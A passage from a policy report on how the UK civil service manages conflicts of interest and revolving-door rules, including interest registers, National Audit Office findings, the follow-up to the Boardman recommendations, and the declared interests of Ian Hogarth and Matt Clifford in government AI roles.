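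The Committee on Standards in Public Life also preferred to bind officials through their contracts, with a parallel legal arrangement for ministers, who have no employment contract. Its report *Standards Matter 2* went further on substance, proposing a two-year ban on joining a company if the official had significant and direct responsibility for policy, regulation or contracts relevant to that company. The report also proposed letting departments and ACOBA ban lobbying for up to five years.

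Contract terms have practical advantages over a statute. The government can put them in new contracts without waiting for Parliament, and it can vary them by job. Private employers already use covenants, so courts know how to handle them. Under English law, a covenant must protect a legitimate interest and go no further than is reasonable. A six-month bar on working on a competitor to a model the researcher had tested would have a good chance of meeting that standard, while a two-year bar on working anywhere in the AI industry probably would not.

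Covenants have drawbacks too. Existing staff would have to agree to new terms, and an unpaid adviser like Greensill has no employment contract in which to include covenants. The government would also find it hard to prove financial loss when someone misused a contact or a secret, so it would usually need to get an injunction quickly. A statute could cover everyone and carry a penalty, but it would be harder to tailor to particular jobs.

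The legal advice is not unanimous. *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (Allott, 2026) reported in July that the Ethics and Integrity Commission, the government's standards watchdog, had heard evidence that the Rules would be unenforceable without criminal sanctions. That may be true of the Rules as they stand, but it is hard to reconcile with the fact that courts enforce covenants without any criminal offence.

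The Conservative government promised "fundamental reforms" in July 2023, including a deed that would legally bind ministers. Susan Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption calculated that the government had accepted fewer than half of the recommendations from Boardman and the standards committee and rejected nearly a third, The Independent reported. Nine months later, Spotlight on Corruption complained in *Britain’s revolving door rules are broken* (2024) that there was still no sign of the reforms. Markson's *Pickles urges three immediate reforms to post-government jobs regulation* (2024) quoted Pickles as saying that the system "is bust and needs fixing". Pickles argued that ministers could introduce some meaningful sanctions without legislation.

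### From ACOBA to the Civil Service Commission

The Labour government closed ACOBA, whose last day was 12 October 2025. The next day, the Commission took over advice on senior officials and special advisers. The Prime Minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over advice on former ministers.

Pat McFadden, then the Cabinet Office minister, said it made sense for bodies that already oversaw standards to do this work. *Revolving-doors shakeup* (Markson, 2025) reports that he also thought ACOBA's process was too slow and put people off government jobs. He asked the Commission to use a shorter process for low-risk roles, such as academic posts, and to audit departments' decisions on junior staff.

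McFadden also wanted the Commission to accept late applications from people who admitted their mistake. Otherwise, he argued, someone who broke the Rules could take a job with no conditions, as Crothers had. Under the Rules that took effect on the day of the handover, departments and the Commission still do not normally accept late applications.

Thomas-Symonds (2025), the minister who announced the transfer, said that ministers who seriously breached the Rules would have to repay any severance payment. The Rules for civil servants carry no financial penalty. The Commission can publish an official's breach on its website and in its annual report, which may embarrass the official.

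ACOBA's final chair warned in a letter that the government had to simplify and strengthen the Rules as well as move the work, Civil Service World's *The end of Acoba* reported. She also said that ACOBA had handled 235 cases in its last six months, after the Cabinet Office paid for more staff.

In *Advising on exits*, Stuart (2025), then the First Civil Service Commissioner, explained that she and three other commissioners would oversee the Commission's advice. She saw a benefit in having one body cover both recruitment and exits, because recruits could learn about the exit restrictions before taking a job. This would be useful for someone who planned to return to an AI company.

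The early public record gives little indication of how strict the Civil Service Commission is. According to a November 2025 copy of its *Published Cases* page, the Commission would publish there ACOBA's final advice on people who started their jobs after the handover. The Commission's *advice under the Business Appointment Rules* states, in notes that apply to all its decisions, that advice is not an endorsement of the job. Since August 2026 the Commission has published monthly figures on how long its cases take.

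Even a full list would give an incomplete picture, because the Commission publishes advice only after someone takes up or announces the job. If it warns that a job is unsuitable and the applicant withdraws, it normally publishes nothing. Boardman noticed the same problem with ACOBA. The National Audit Office found in 2017 that applications were never "turned down", but he understood that people often dropped unsuitable ones after informal discussions. Published decisions may make both bodies look more lenient than they were.

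### Stronger rules and movement between sectors

The complaint that the Rules are "toothless" is largely right. An official who ignores a lobbying ban faces bad publicity, and the new employer faces no direct penalty. Bad publicity is some deterrent to a permanent secretary who wants a seat on a company board, but very little to an engineer who is unknown to the press.

But the Ethics and Integrity Commission warned that a punitive system might deter talented outsiders and weaken the civil service. This is a serious concern for the AI Security Institute, because it hires people who may expect to return to the AI industry. A researcher who accepts a pay cut for two years might not accept another two years outside the field. How many people the present Rules deter is a separate question, and McFadden's point was about slow decisions as much as strict ones.

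A department could make its rules both faster and stronger by clearing most moves within days and restricting only leavers who have seen a competitor's secrets or handled a company's contracts. For those few, a short covenant with pay during any waiting period would be fairer than an unenforceable request, because recruits would know the restrictions before joining.

The Ethics and Integrity Commission recommended in July 2026 that the Cabinet Office explore sanctions, including against employers, and publish a central register of serious breaches. According to Allott, the register would name both the individual and the company. Naming companies is a promising idea for the AI industry, because a large developer that wants government contracts, or a say in how the government tests its models, has more to lose from being listed than one of its engineers does.

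On 17 November 2026 the Civil Service Commission published its own review of the Rules, which ministers had requested, and recommended ways to modernise them. The Institute for Government's *Modernising post-government employment rules is long overdue* (2026) linked the reform to the wider aim of opening up the civil service. The government owns the Rules, so ministers must decide whether to adopt the changes. They could settle the position of inward secondees by adding one sentence to the list of people covered and another saying whether a return to the home employer counts as a new appointment.

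## Checking that the rules are followed: registers, audits and reform since 2021

Departments make most of their decisions about outside interests in private. An outsider can check whether a department has published the documents that the guidance calls for, but can rarely check how it handled a particular person's case. Auditors can ask to see the declaration forms. Audits since 2021 suggest that departments have become fairly good at collecting declarations from senior staff but are still poor at checking them.

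### Checks inside the department

Senior officials' annual declarations of interests date from the weeks after Greensill Capital collapsed. In *Management of Outside Interests in the Civil Service* (2021), a Cabinet Office letter to MPs, Simon Case promised that all senior civil servants would make a declaration to their permanent secretary at least once a year, even if they had no relevant interests. Case had just asked permanent secretaries to look for conflicts among their senior staff. They reported none, but they had only about a week to look, so they probably relied on what officials had already declared.

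Under current UK government guidance, members of the Senior Civil Service confirm every year that their declarations are up to date. Their department's records must cover ten kinds of interest, the line manager's judgement and any mitigations. Senior secondees, such as a director on loan from an AI company, should also give this annual confirmation.

Each department must also have a senior officer responsible for interests, usually the HR director, who makes sure managers follow the policy and treat similar cases alike. That officer assesses the annual returns with the permanent secretary and the audit and risk committee, which oversees the department's controls on behalf of its board. The committee must also examine how the department applies the Business Appointment Rules.

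Case had also planned for every department to send the Cabinet Office an annual assurance that it was managing outside interests properly. The present guidance does not mention this assurance, which would have given the centre of government a way to notice if a department had stopped checking.

### What the public can see

In its annual report, a department must give an assurance about its policy on outside interests and confirm that the policy applies to all staff. It must also publish, in the report or elsewhere, the relevant interests of its permanent secretary and any other officials on its board. Readers can see whether the report contains the assurance, but they cannot check whether it is justified.

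Departments must also publish a register of the paid outside jobs held by their senior civil servants. Trendall (2023), in *Cabinet Office to create register of senior civil servants’ second jobs*, reported that the Cabinet Office would link to all the registers from a single page. Each entry gives the official's name and post, the outside employer and the outside role. Departments have to include jobs that pose no conflict, and share options or a donation to charity in place of a fee count as payment. They can withhold an entry if publishing it would create a security risk.

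The registers vary widely. The Crown Commercial Service's *SCS Declaration of Paid Outside Employment* reports no outside jobs for 2023–24. The Scottish Government's *Senior officials' outside employment* lists a netball coach and a chief executive whose three hours of consultation led to a donation to Cancer Research UK. HMRC, the tax authority, last updated its register in June 2026.

A register like this would have made Bill Crothers's job at Greensill Capital public, but only after the end of the financial year, by which time he had left government. It would have included the job even though he held it alongside his government post for only about three months, because departments must list jobs that ended during the year and officials who have since left.

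The entries are too brief to show how a department dealt with a conflict. For example, the Cabinet Office's *SCS Declaration of Paid Outside Employment* (2023) lists its chief information security officer as a security adviser to the board of Graphnet Health. Both roles concern security, so a manager should have considered the overlap. The manager may have had good reasons to approve the role and set limits on it, but the register has no column for either.

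| Person | Annual confirmation | What the department must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretary or other official on the board | Required | Relevant interests and paid outside jobs |
| Other member of the SCS | Required | Paid outside jobs only |
| Secondee in a senior post | Required | The same as for other senior officials, but it is unclear whether the home job counts |
| Civil servant or secondee below the SCS | Left to the department | Nothing |

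Most officials' shareholdings, family ties, past employers and voluntary roles therefore stay private. Every declaration by staff below the SCS, including most of the AI Security Institute's researchers, also stays private. Anyone who wants to know whether a researcher used to work for the company whose model they are testing has to rely on what the researcher or the institute chooses to make public.

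The most important fact about a secondee is who employs them, but the register may not show this, even for senior secondees. The guidance describes the jobs to publish as those held "in addition to" a civil service job. A seconded director has only one job, with the home employer, so a department could reasonably leave it out. The Civil Service Commission's monthly lists do not reliably provide the missing information.

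An extra column in the register would be enough to publish the name of each secondee's home employer. Secondees already agree in the template contract that the department may disclose it. There are good reasons not to publish every declaration in full, but they hardly apply to an employer's name. A full form may contain details of an official's debts or a relative's job, and people might declare less if they expected strangers to read it.

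### What the National Audit Office found

In November 2024 the National Audit Office published a study of how public bodies manage conflicts of interest, alongside its guide to good practice. The study was the first assessment of how well the 2022 guidance worked, because the government had not centrally managed the guidance's introduction or checked the results.

The auditors worked from April to September 2024. They reviewed documents and interviewed officials at six bodies: the Cabinet Office, the Ministry of Defence, the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, Defence Equipment & Support, the Environment Agency and NHS England. They also surveyed all 16 ministerial departments and 19 other large public bodies, and all 35 replied. These included DSIT, which then housed the AI Security Institute, but the study does not give DSIT's answers separately.

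The auditors did not look for undeclared conflicts or test whether declarations were complete. They verified the survey answers in only two areas, although the bodies had some reason to describe their own systems favourably.

Of the 35 bodies, 71% said they had changed their systems in response to the 2022 guidance, and 83% thought there was still room for improvement. Among departments and agencies, which have to follow the guidance, 96% said they collected annual declarations from senior staff, but only 36% collected them from all staff.

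Far fewer departments and agencies carried out the checks that should follow once declarations are collected. Only 18% met all the requirements for audit committees to scrutinise senior staff's declarations. In 36%, the accounting officer, normally the permanent secretary, reviewed the declarations personally.

Most bodies did not know how many of their staff had made a declaration, since only ten of the 35 collected figures centrally. Among five bodies that required a declaration from everyone and shared their figures with the auditors, one had reached 100% and the others were between 81% and 95%. In an organisation of 200 people, about the size of the AI Security Institute, a rate between 81% and 95% would leave 10 to 38 people without a declaration. Collecting the figures can help. The Environment Agency found that only 31% of its line managers had reviewed their staff's declarations in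 2023. After its leaders pressed for more reviews, the figure rose to 76% in 2024.

The six case studies revealed problems that a survey could easily miss:

- None of the six bodies could show that it routinely checked whether staff had declared everything.
- Only one could show that it checked whether people kept to the mitigations they had agreed.
- One manager's mitigation created a new conflict, which a second reader might have caught.
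- One body believed that a county councillor had tried to use a position there to obtain privileged information for council work, but it imposed no sanction.

The second finding is the most serious for a body that tests AI models. A manager may record that a researcher will stay away from tests of a former employer's models, but the record is of little use if nobody checks that this happens. The institute could check more easily than most departments, by looking at who has opened the test files.

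Public bodies also rarely expected project leaders to ask about conflicts of interest in their teams. Only nine of the 35 bodies made junior staff's declarations available to their direct teams. In a body that does neither, the person running a model test might not know that a colleague was supposed to stay out of it.

Procurement teams did better. One public body needed a company's help to write the specification for a planned purchase, and the company might later have bid for the contract. The body required the company to separate the staff who advised on the purchase from those who would prepare a bid. It also trained everyone who joined the programme and kept people with conflicts of interest out of decisions. A department could use a similar arrangement for a secondee whose home employer might bid for its work.

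Only one of the 35 bodies reported using formal sanctions in the previous year, for two cases of serious misconduct, while 13 did not hold the information centrally. A body that does not check declarations cannot tell whether few sanctions mean that few people broke the rules.

The findings on the Cabinet Office are now relevant to the AI Security Institute, which moved there in July 2026. In 2024 the Cabinet Office had no electronic register of its own staff's conflicts of interest, although its guidance told departments that they should ideally have one. Its business areas kept their own records, and the head of each gave the audit committee a rating of how confident they were that staff had complied. If the Cabinet Office still works this way, the institute's leaders may be rating their own organisation's compliance.

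The National Audit Office recommended that the government expect every member of staff to make a declaration each year. It also wanted the Cabinet Office to set a minimum standard for departments' systems, and internal auditors to check, among other things, whether people had carried out their mitigations. Some bodies had already built workable registers with ordinary Google or Microsoft software, so cost is a weak objection.

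The Cabinet Office updated its guidance 16 days before the study came out, and that version was still in force in June 2026. The guidance requires annual confirmation only from senior staff and leaves departments to design their own systems.

### What became of Boardman's recommendations

In July 2023, the UK government responded to Boardman and, in the same document, to two committees that had examined similar issues. It rejected his proposed pre-appointment rule and promised to reform the rules on leaving. Four other recommendations concerned how departments check people's conduct while they are in post.

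| Boardman's recommendation | The government's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Create an effective way to make sure departments comply with the rules | Existing leaders share the responsibility, and the government will clarify who does what | No new compliance function |
| Improve the management of conflicts of interest | The 2022 guidance, annual confirmation by the SCS, and training | Adopted, with weak checks in practice |
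| Make approval of second jobs more open and better regulated | Departments publish senior officials' paid outside jobs | Partly adopted |
| Strengthen whistleblowing | Civil Service HR already improves the process continuously | No specific change announced |

The compliance function was the most ambitious of these. Boardman wanted compliance specialists inside departments, coordinated by a central team in the Cabinet Office. Durrant hoped that this would lead officials to check that they were following the rules, rather than assuming, as they had before, that all was well until something went wrong. Spotlight on Corruption also welcomed the idea in 2021, but asked who would oversee the specialists and protect them from pressure from ministers.

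The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee was more cautious. It accepted that a new function might overlap with teams that already did some of this work, but still wanted the government to find another way to coordinate the work. The risk of overlap is a fair objection to Boardman's design. Managers might also come to see conflicts of interest as the specialists' problem.

The government did not make these arguments, but listed the people who already shared responsibility, from ministers and permanent secretaries to HR and finance directors, and promised to clarify their duties. The Institute for Government counted this as a rejection, as did Spotlight on Corruption (2023), which complained that the government had given no reasons. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, however, had rated its own version of the recommendation as partly implemented. "Rejected" is the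 better description, because clarifying existing duties does not give anyone the job of checking compliance across government.

When many people are responsible for checking interests, each may assume that someone else has done it, as the Greensill affair showed. Having one senior officer for interests oversee declarations in each department reduces this risk. But that officer reports to the permanent secretary, and the guidance does not require them to report to anyone outside the department.

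The government's response on second jobs pointed to the new duty to publish senior officials' outside jobs, so the Institute for Government was too harsh in recording that the government had made no commitment to change. But nobody outside the department has to approve a second job, which was the gap in Crothers's case, and the public learns about the job only afterwards.

Boardman argued that whistleblowing needed to improve because many civil servants did not know how to raise a concern or doubted that anyone would investigate it properly. He proposed letting them report concerns to someone outside the civil service, such as the chair of the department's audit committee. Spotlight on Corruption thought he should also have dealt with retaliation against people who speak up.

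An outside route for raising concerns would be useful for secondments. Close colleagues are most likely to notice that a secondee is favouring the home employer, but they may be reluctant to complain to the manager who arranged the secondment. In 2012 the concerns about Greensill went to Heywood, who was his sponsor.

In November 2024 an MP asked what progress the government had made on Boardman's recommendations about secondments. Georgia Gould, then a Cabinet Office minister, replied four days after the National Audit Office published its study. In her answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, she described efforts to promote secondments but did not identify any recommendation the government had carried out. This was partly because Boardman had made no formal recommendation specifically about secondments, but Gould could have said whether secondees now had the safeguards he wanted for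 every route into government.

### Outside audits and the new ethics body

The Civil Service Commission's recruitment audits show how much self-reporting can miss. The Commission's *Departmental Compliance* records 39 full audits and 28 interim ones in 2024–25. Known breaches of the recruitment rules rose from 71 to 234 that year, 99 of them serious, according to Civil Service World's *Which departments need to improve their recruitment practices?*. The Commission attributed the rise to its audits finding more breaches than departments had reported themselves in earlier years. The rise is therefore good evidence that the earlier figures were too low, not that recruitment got worse. Figures on conflicts of interest still come mostly from departments themselves.

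For 2025–26 the Commission concentrated its recruitment audits on organisations it had concerns about. These audits can reveal that a department extended a secondment without permission, but they are not designed to check whether anyone addressed the secondee's shareholdings.

The Commission is also starting to audit how departments handle applications under the Business Appointment Rules from leavers below director general. The Civil Service Commission's *The Audit Process* describes a first round covering 20 ministerial departments, and in March 2026 the Commission expected to start publishing results in the autumn. The audits should be most useful for grades below the SCS, because outsiders can already read summaries of decisions on SCS1 and SCS2 leavers, such as the Cabinet Office's for April to June 2026, published on 24 September. But an auditor who starts from the applications will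 not easily find a researcher who should have applied but didn't.

The Ethics and Integrity Commission, which replaced the Committee on Standards in Public Life in October 2025, works on standards more broadly. It launched two reviews and published one report in its first year, according to its publication *The Ethics & Integrity Commission, One Year On*. In that report, the commission made proposals on exits and called for more openness about who tries to influence ministers and senior officials, as Allott reported.

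Much of the watchdog's other work concerns codes of conduct. Civil Service World's *Ethics watchdog to help public bodies develop culture of 'everyday selflessness'* (2026) reported in July that the watchdog would help public authorities use new ethical codes to change their culture. In August it asked for evidence on ethical codes, particularly from current and former public-sector employees (Civil Service World, *Watchdog launches call for evidence on ethical codes*, 2026).

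In October 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission wrote to the Prime Minister to ask for faster reform. Its *Annual Letter to the Prime Minister on the health of ethical standards* lists lobbying and the conduct rules for local government among the areas that need it.

New codes may help, because declarations depend on people being willing to make them. But the National Audit Office found officials who were already trying to do the right thing, often erring on the side of caution, in bodies that had no reliable way to record or check what they did. It thought poor behaviour was more likely where staff lacked simple systems.

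Neither of the Civil Service Commission's audit programmes is aimed at the period while a secondee is in post, when a manager is supposed to enforce the agreed limits. Ministers used section 17 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act to ask the Commission to audit exits, and they could use it again to request an audit of a sample of secondees' files. An auditor could check whether each declaration came before the agreement, whether the manager recorded the limits, and whether anyone later confirmed that the secondee had kept to them.

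## Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford: published interests and agreed limits

Outsiders can read much of what the investors Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford declared about their interests when they took leading roles in the government's AI work, though they cannot read secondees' declarations. Hogarth chaired what is now the AI Security Institute from its first weeks as a taskforce. Clifford sat on its advisory board and led the review behind the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. DSIT classed both as direct ministerial appointees, and neither was a civil servant or a secondee. That category is the closest to Lex Greensill's first role, so their cases are a good test of whether the government now handles such appointments better.

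### The roles and their dates

Hogarth founded the venture capital fund Plural. As chair of the taskforce, he reported directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, according to *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government's 18 June 2023 announcement of his appointment. Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in people who want to start technology companies. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science, under a separate appointment to its board.

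The dates in the table come mainly from DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* and DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*.

| Role | Dates | Delay before DSIT published his interests |
|---|---|---|
| Hogarth: chair of the taskforce, later the institute | 12 June 2023 to 9 December 2025, in three terms | 16 months |
| Clifford: Prime Minister's representative to the AI Safety Summit | 1 August to 2 November 2023 | 14 months |
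| Clifford: member of the institute's advisory board, and its vice-chair | From 3 November 2023 | 11 months |
| Clifford: lead reviewer for the Action Plan | 22 July to 3 September 2024 | 11 weeks |
| Clifford: Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser | 13 January to the end of July 2025 | None, as a register already existed |

Hogarth and Clifford worked part-time. Murray (2025) told Parliament in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* that Hogarth's last term required ten days a year and Clifford's adviser role required one day a week. Clark (2025) says in *Matt Clifford* that the adviser role was unpaid.

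DSIT did not keep track of the dates very well. Clifford left the adviser role at the end of July 2025 (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*), but in December Murray's answer to an MP's question still listed the appointment as current and gave a start date a year too early. The MP had also asked what each appointee was paid, but the answer did not include this.

### What Boardman recommended

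Boardman's fifth recommendation covered appointments of this kind. He called the process "opaque and poorly understood", especially for unpaid posts, which people in government seemed to think were less risky. He wanted a code of practice that applied whether or not the person was paid, and he wanted a minister to expressly approve every appointment.

Under Boardman's scheme, the appointment letter would name the minister as well as a line manager. The appointee would disclose every actual, potential and perceived conflict, including any material shareholding, and agree mitigations with the line manager. These would restrict share dealing and new jobs during the appointment and for a period afterwards. The department would decide at the outset what the appointee could do after leaving, and write it into the letter as a covenant or a duty to get clearance from ACOBA.

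He also wanted ministers to explain in the department's annual report why they had not held a competition. If officials thought a candidate's conflicts were too serious and the minister disagreed, the minister would have to overrule them in writing. In his third recommendation, he added that departments should publish direct appointees' material conflicts unless they had an exceptional reason not to, such as security.

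### Hogarth sold his AI shares

Hogarth agreed limits with Sarah Munby, then DSIT's permanent secretary, and they took effect on 14 June 2023. He could not hold investments directly related to the taskforce's work. He had to stay out of procurement decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest, and he could not pass non-public information to his outside interests.

Four of Hogarth's investments fell within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic and Stability AI, which build AI models, and Conjecture and Lakera, which work on AI safety and security. He sold his stakes in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a London AI company, although DSIT did not think it was in scope.

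Hogarth sold his stakes at their value in June 2023, when he became chair. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stake was worth £100,000 then and £300,000 by the time he sold it. He would still have received £100,000, so he had nothing to gain from a decision that helped the company in the meantime. This is a better safeguard than a promise to sell, because shares in private companies can take months to sell. But the buyer would have gained the other £200,000, and DSIT did not name the buyers. Nothing suggests that Hogarth sold to anyone close to him, but a sentence in the register could have ruled it out.

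The sales took time. In October 2023 Munby wrote that she and Hogarth "are putting in place appropriate mitigations" for each holding, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By June, AI companies had already promised the taskforce early access to their models, so for some months Hogarth may have been leading work with companies in which he still owned shares. The fixed price was the public's main protection in that period.

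Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural but had to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. He also kept directorships at several start-ups and chaired one of them, the quantum software company Phasecraft. His wife runs Supercritical, a carbon removal company, and has her own investments. DSIT judged her investments and the rest of his to be out of scope and did not list them, so readers have to trust its view of what the institute's work might affect.

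### Clifford kept most of his

Clifford had far more to declare than Hogarth. In February 2025 his register listed direct shareholdings in 39 companies, shareholdings in four more through a partnership, and six private funds. The companies included Helsing, which makes AI for the military, and the San Francisco Compute Company, which sells access to AI computing power. He was linked to Hogarth through one of the funds, which was Plural's, and through his shares in Phasecraft. These links are not improper, but they made the two men less useful as checks on each other at the institute.

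Matt Clifford declared that a family member worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit, and had recently been on secondment to DSIT. Among other posts, he was chief executive of Entrepreneur First, sat on another investment firm's advisory committee and held several unpaid directorships.

DSIT set 15 conditions for the adviser role. The most important covered companies with a significant part of their business in AI, AI safety tools, digital skills in the UK, or computing infrastructure. Within those fields, Clifford:

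- could not make new investments
- could not change the size of his holdings without the permanent secretary's written agreement
- had to accept the permanent secretary's decision on whether he could keep any gain from an approved sale
- had to stay out of investment decisions

He also had to stay out of every public procurement decision. Although he was Entrepreneur First's chief executive, he could take no part in its investment decisions until ten weeks after he left his government role. The firm could not invest in any company in these fields that he had advised since his appointment. The permanent secretary could lift the restrictions on Entrepreneur First for a particular sub-sector after confirming that Clifford had no commercially valuable secrets about government policy there.

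Faculty was the only company whose shares Clifford had to sell. He had six months to try to sell them, for no more than they were worth when he signed the agreement. He had sold them all by February 2025, but he still owned them in the summer of 2024, when he was leading the review of AI policy.

Freezing a shareholding stops its owner from trading on inside information, but the owner can still gain when a policy makes the shares more valuable. Clifford's job was partly to advise on policies that the UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* describes as "designed to grow the UK AI sector". Another condition required him to withdraw from discussing any matter in which he had a financial interest. Read literally, it would have kept him out of most of the job. DSIT presumably meant matters that affected particular companies, but the condition does not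 include that limit.

### How the interests became public

DSIT at first refused to publish Hogarth's agreement. In September 2023 Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, asked what DSIT had done about his conflicts of interest. Munby replied that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement but that it was "commercially sensitive". She offered a short summary and a meeting instead.

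The committee questioned Hogarth in public and Munby in private. In its February report (House of Lords, 2024), members said they were reassured that the government took the issue seriously and saw no suggestion of a link between Hogarth's investments and changes in policy. But they found that DSIT had set no deadline for confirming that the mitigations were complete and had told the public too little about them. They recommended a public statement within six months of any high-profile AI appointment, which for Hogarth would have meant by December 2023.

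DSIT added his interests to its website on 18 October 2024 (DSIT, 2024). Commercial sensitivity was a fair reason to keep quiet about a sale while he was looking for a buyer, but not to withhold the three general rules he had agreed to. DSIT could have published those rules on the day it announced his appointment.

A freedom of information request seems to have prompted DSIT to publish Clifford's interests. On 12 September 2024 someone asked for the declarations of two Faculty shareholders with roles at DSIT, Clifford and Saul Klein. The request also covered the permanent secretary's correspondence with them and the number of potential conflicts officials had identified in Clifford's work on the Action Plan. DSIT replied on 10 October and published Clifford's interests on its website the same day. It then withheld his declaration on the ground that the information was already accessible.

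DSIT released Clifford's appointment letter and terms but withheld the value of his shareholdings, his banking arrangements, a home address, the names of junior officials and some other sensitive personal information. It held no correspondence with Klein about his declaration. It also had no total for Clifford's conflicts, and said the permanent secretary had instead agreed "comprehensive and robust mitigations".

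The missing values of the shareholdings matter more than the missing total, because a count of conflicts would not show how serious they were. Without the values, a reader cannot tell whether a shareholding was worth £500 or £5 million. DSIT could have published a range for each holding without revealing Clifford's exact wealth.

The register was also incomplete. In January 2025 Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that Clifford had joined the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million investment fund focused on AI, a month before he started the review. The newsletter understood that he had told DSIT about the role, but DSIT left it off the public register. Clifford said the role was unpaid and that he had attended no meetings and given no advice on any AI company. He left the board the week the newsletter began asking about it.

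Two months later Democracy for Sale published, in *Revealed*, a list it had obtained through another information request. Entrepreneur First held stakes in 449 technology companies, bringing the number in which Clifford had an interest to nearly 500. The public register had named fewer than one in ten of them. It did name Entrepreneur First, so readers knew that he had an interest in the firm's holdings, but not what they were.

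One example was Accurx, which had earned at least £27 million over four years by selling software to the NHS. The register listed Clifford's unpaid directorship there but not the stake of about 12% that Entrepreneur First held for him and other investors. Clifford said he had never worked on health policy that affected Accurx.

DSIT said he had declared all his relevant interests to it. If so, he did what Greensill had failed to do, and the fault lay with the department. It apparently thought the firm's investments were commercially sensitive. That may have been true of some recent deals, but it is hard to believe of all 449 companies.

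### The two arrangements against recommendation 5

| Boardman's safeguard | Hogarth | Clifford as AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| A named minister | The technology secretary appointed him | The same |
| A responsible official | The permanent secretary | The permanent secretary |
| Written disclosure and mitigations | Yes, in a signed statement | Yes, in his terms of appointment |
| Publication of material conflicts | Late, but with the main holdings named | Partial, with most of his firm's investments missing |
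| Restrictions after the role | The Business Appointment Rules, according to Munby | Ten weeks away from his firm's investment decisions, then a discussion |

Both arrangements meet Boardman's standard for disclosure to the department. Greensill wrote his own conflict clause and exempted financiers from it, whereas DSIT's conditions dealt directly with investing. The rule on sale prices goes further than anything Boardman suggested. DSIT also set 15 conditions for Clifford's unpaid job of one day a week, which shows it did not treat unpaid work as harmless.

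The permanent secretary was more senior than the line manager Boardman had in mind, which helps when an appointee has the Prime Minister's support. But someone who runs a department is unlikely to know which meetings an adviser attended or what was on the agenda. Munby promised "regular checks and controls" on Hogarth's interests, but DSIT's register does not record whether anyone carried them out.

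The restrictions on Clifford after his role fall well short of Boardman's proposal that departments settle an appointee's future activities at the start. Clifford only had to talk to the permanent secretary about how any inside information might affect his later investments. None of the 15 conditions required him to get approval for a new job after he left.

### Should investors shape AI policy?

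Critics objected to Clifford's role itself as well as to the missing paperwork. An industry source told Democracy for Sale that entrepreneurs should be involved, but that one man with so many AI investments should not write the policy and have ministers accept all of it on the day he published it. The government had agreed to all 50 of his recommendations. Entrepreneur First's chief operating officer also sat on the board of the Startup Coalition, a lobby group that supported letting AI developers use copyrighted work without permission. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge, argued that ministers should consult a wider range of experts.

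This criticism applies even if everyone acts honestly. An investor may sincerely believe that what helps start-ups helps the country, and recusal from decisions about individual companies will not correct that belief. The Lords committee similarly worried about "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink", and suggested that the government build outside challenge into its policy work. According to Computer Weekly, Stowell later complained that the government's reply did too little about capture.

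The defence of such appointments is that people who understand the AI industry have usually worked or invested in it. The government cited Hogarth's commercial experience and connections as reasons for appointing him. The House of Lords committee accepted that some conflicts were inevitable and praised people who lost money by entering public service, as Hogarth presumably did if his shares rose after June 2023. Clifford agreed that it was crucial to manage conflicts carefully and thought DSIT's mitigations did so.

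The defence is stronger for Hogarth than for Clifford. Hogarth led a body that studied a small number of companies, so selling a few stakes removed most of the direct conflict. Clifford advised on the growth of a whole industry in which he had hundreds of interests, and only leaving his own firm would have had the same effect. His knowledge was a good reason to consult him, but a weaker reason to have him lead the review and then advise on carrying out its recommendations, unless someone without investments in the field had an equal say.

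### What they did next

Hogarth's position after 2025 is unclear. Murray listed Hogarth's appointment as ending on 9 December 2025, but the AI Security Institute's website still named him as chair in June 2026. If he had stayed on, his register should have shown another term.

Clifford joined Anthropic in September 2026 as managing director for international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. His ten-week restriction had ended in October 2025. A senior civil servant who left government on the same day as Clifford would have been subject to the Business Appointment Rules until the end of July 2027, and would almost certainly have had to apply before taking the job.

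*Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (The Next Web) reported that Clifford planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, which had a commercial licence with Anthropic. Officials had learned of his new job on 31 July and agreed mitigations in August, including recusal from decisions that could benefit Anthropic. Anthropic said that he would recuse himself and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided what to buy (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

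Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, four days after the job became public, and said he did not want it to distract from ARIA's work. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper.

Ministers asked Clifford to stay until 6 November while they began looking for a successor. McDonald (2026), the science minister, set stricter terms for those two months. The terms barred ARIA from agreeing any partnership with Anthropic and required Clifford to stay out of decisions that might give the company a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly. ARIA also had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the mitigations, which DSIT's published conditions for the adviser role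 had not required.

The letter dealt only with ARIA. DSIT's register gives no end date for Clifford's seat on the advisory board of the AI Security Institute, which tests Anthropic's models. In January 2026, ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) still listed him as that board's vice-chair, but it also still listed him as the Prime Minister's adviser, a job he had left in July. Jade Leung was appointed the institute's vice-chair three weeks after Clifford moved to Anthropic.

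Onwurah had also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to be managed by recusal. McDonald said he was confident in the mitigations and asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the process, but he did not give an example of a conflict that would require someone to give up a role.

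## Technical staff from AI companies and research nonprofits

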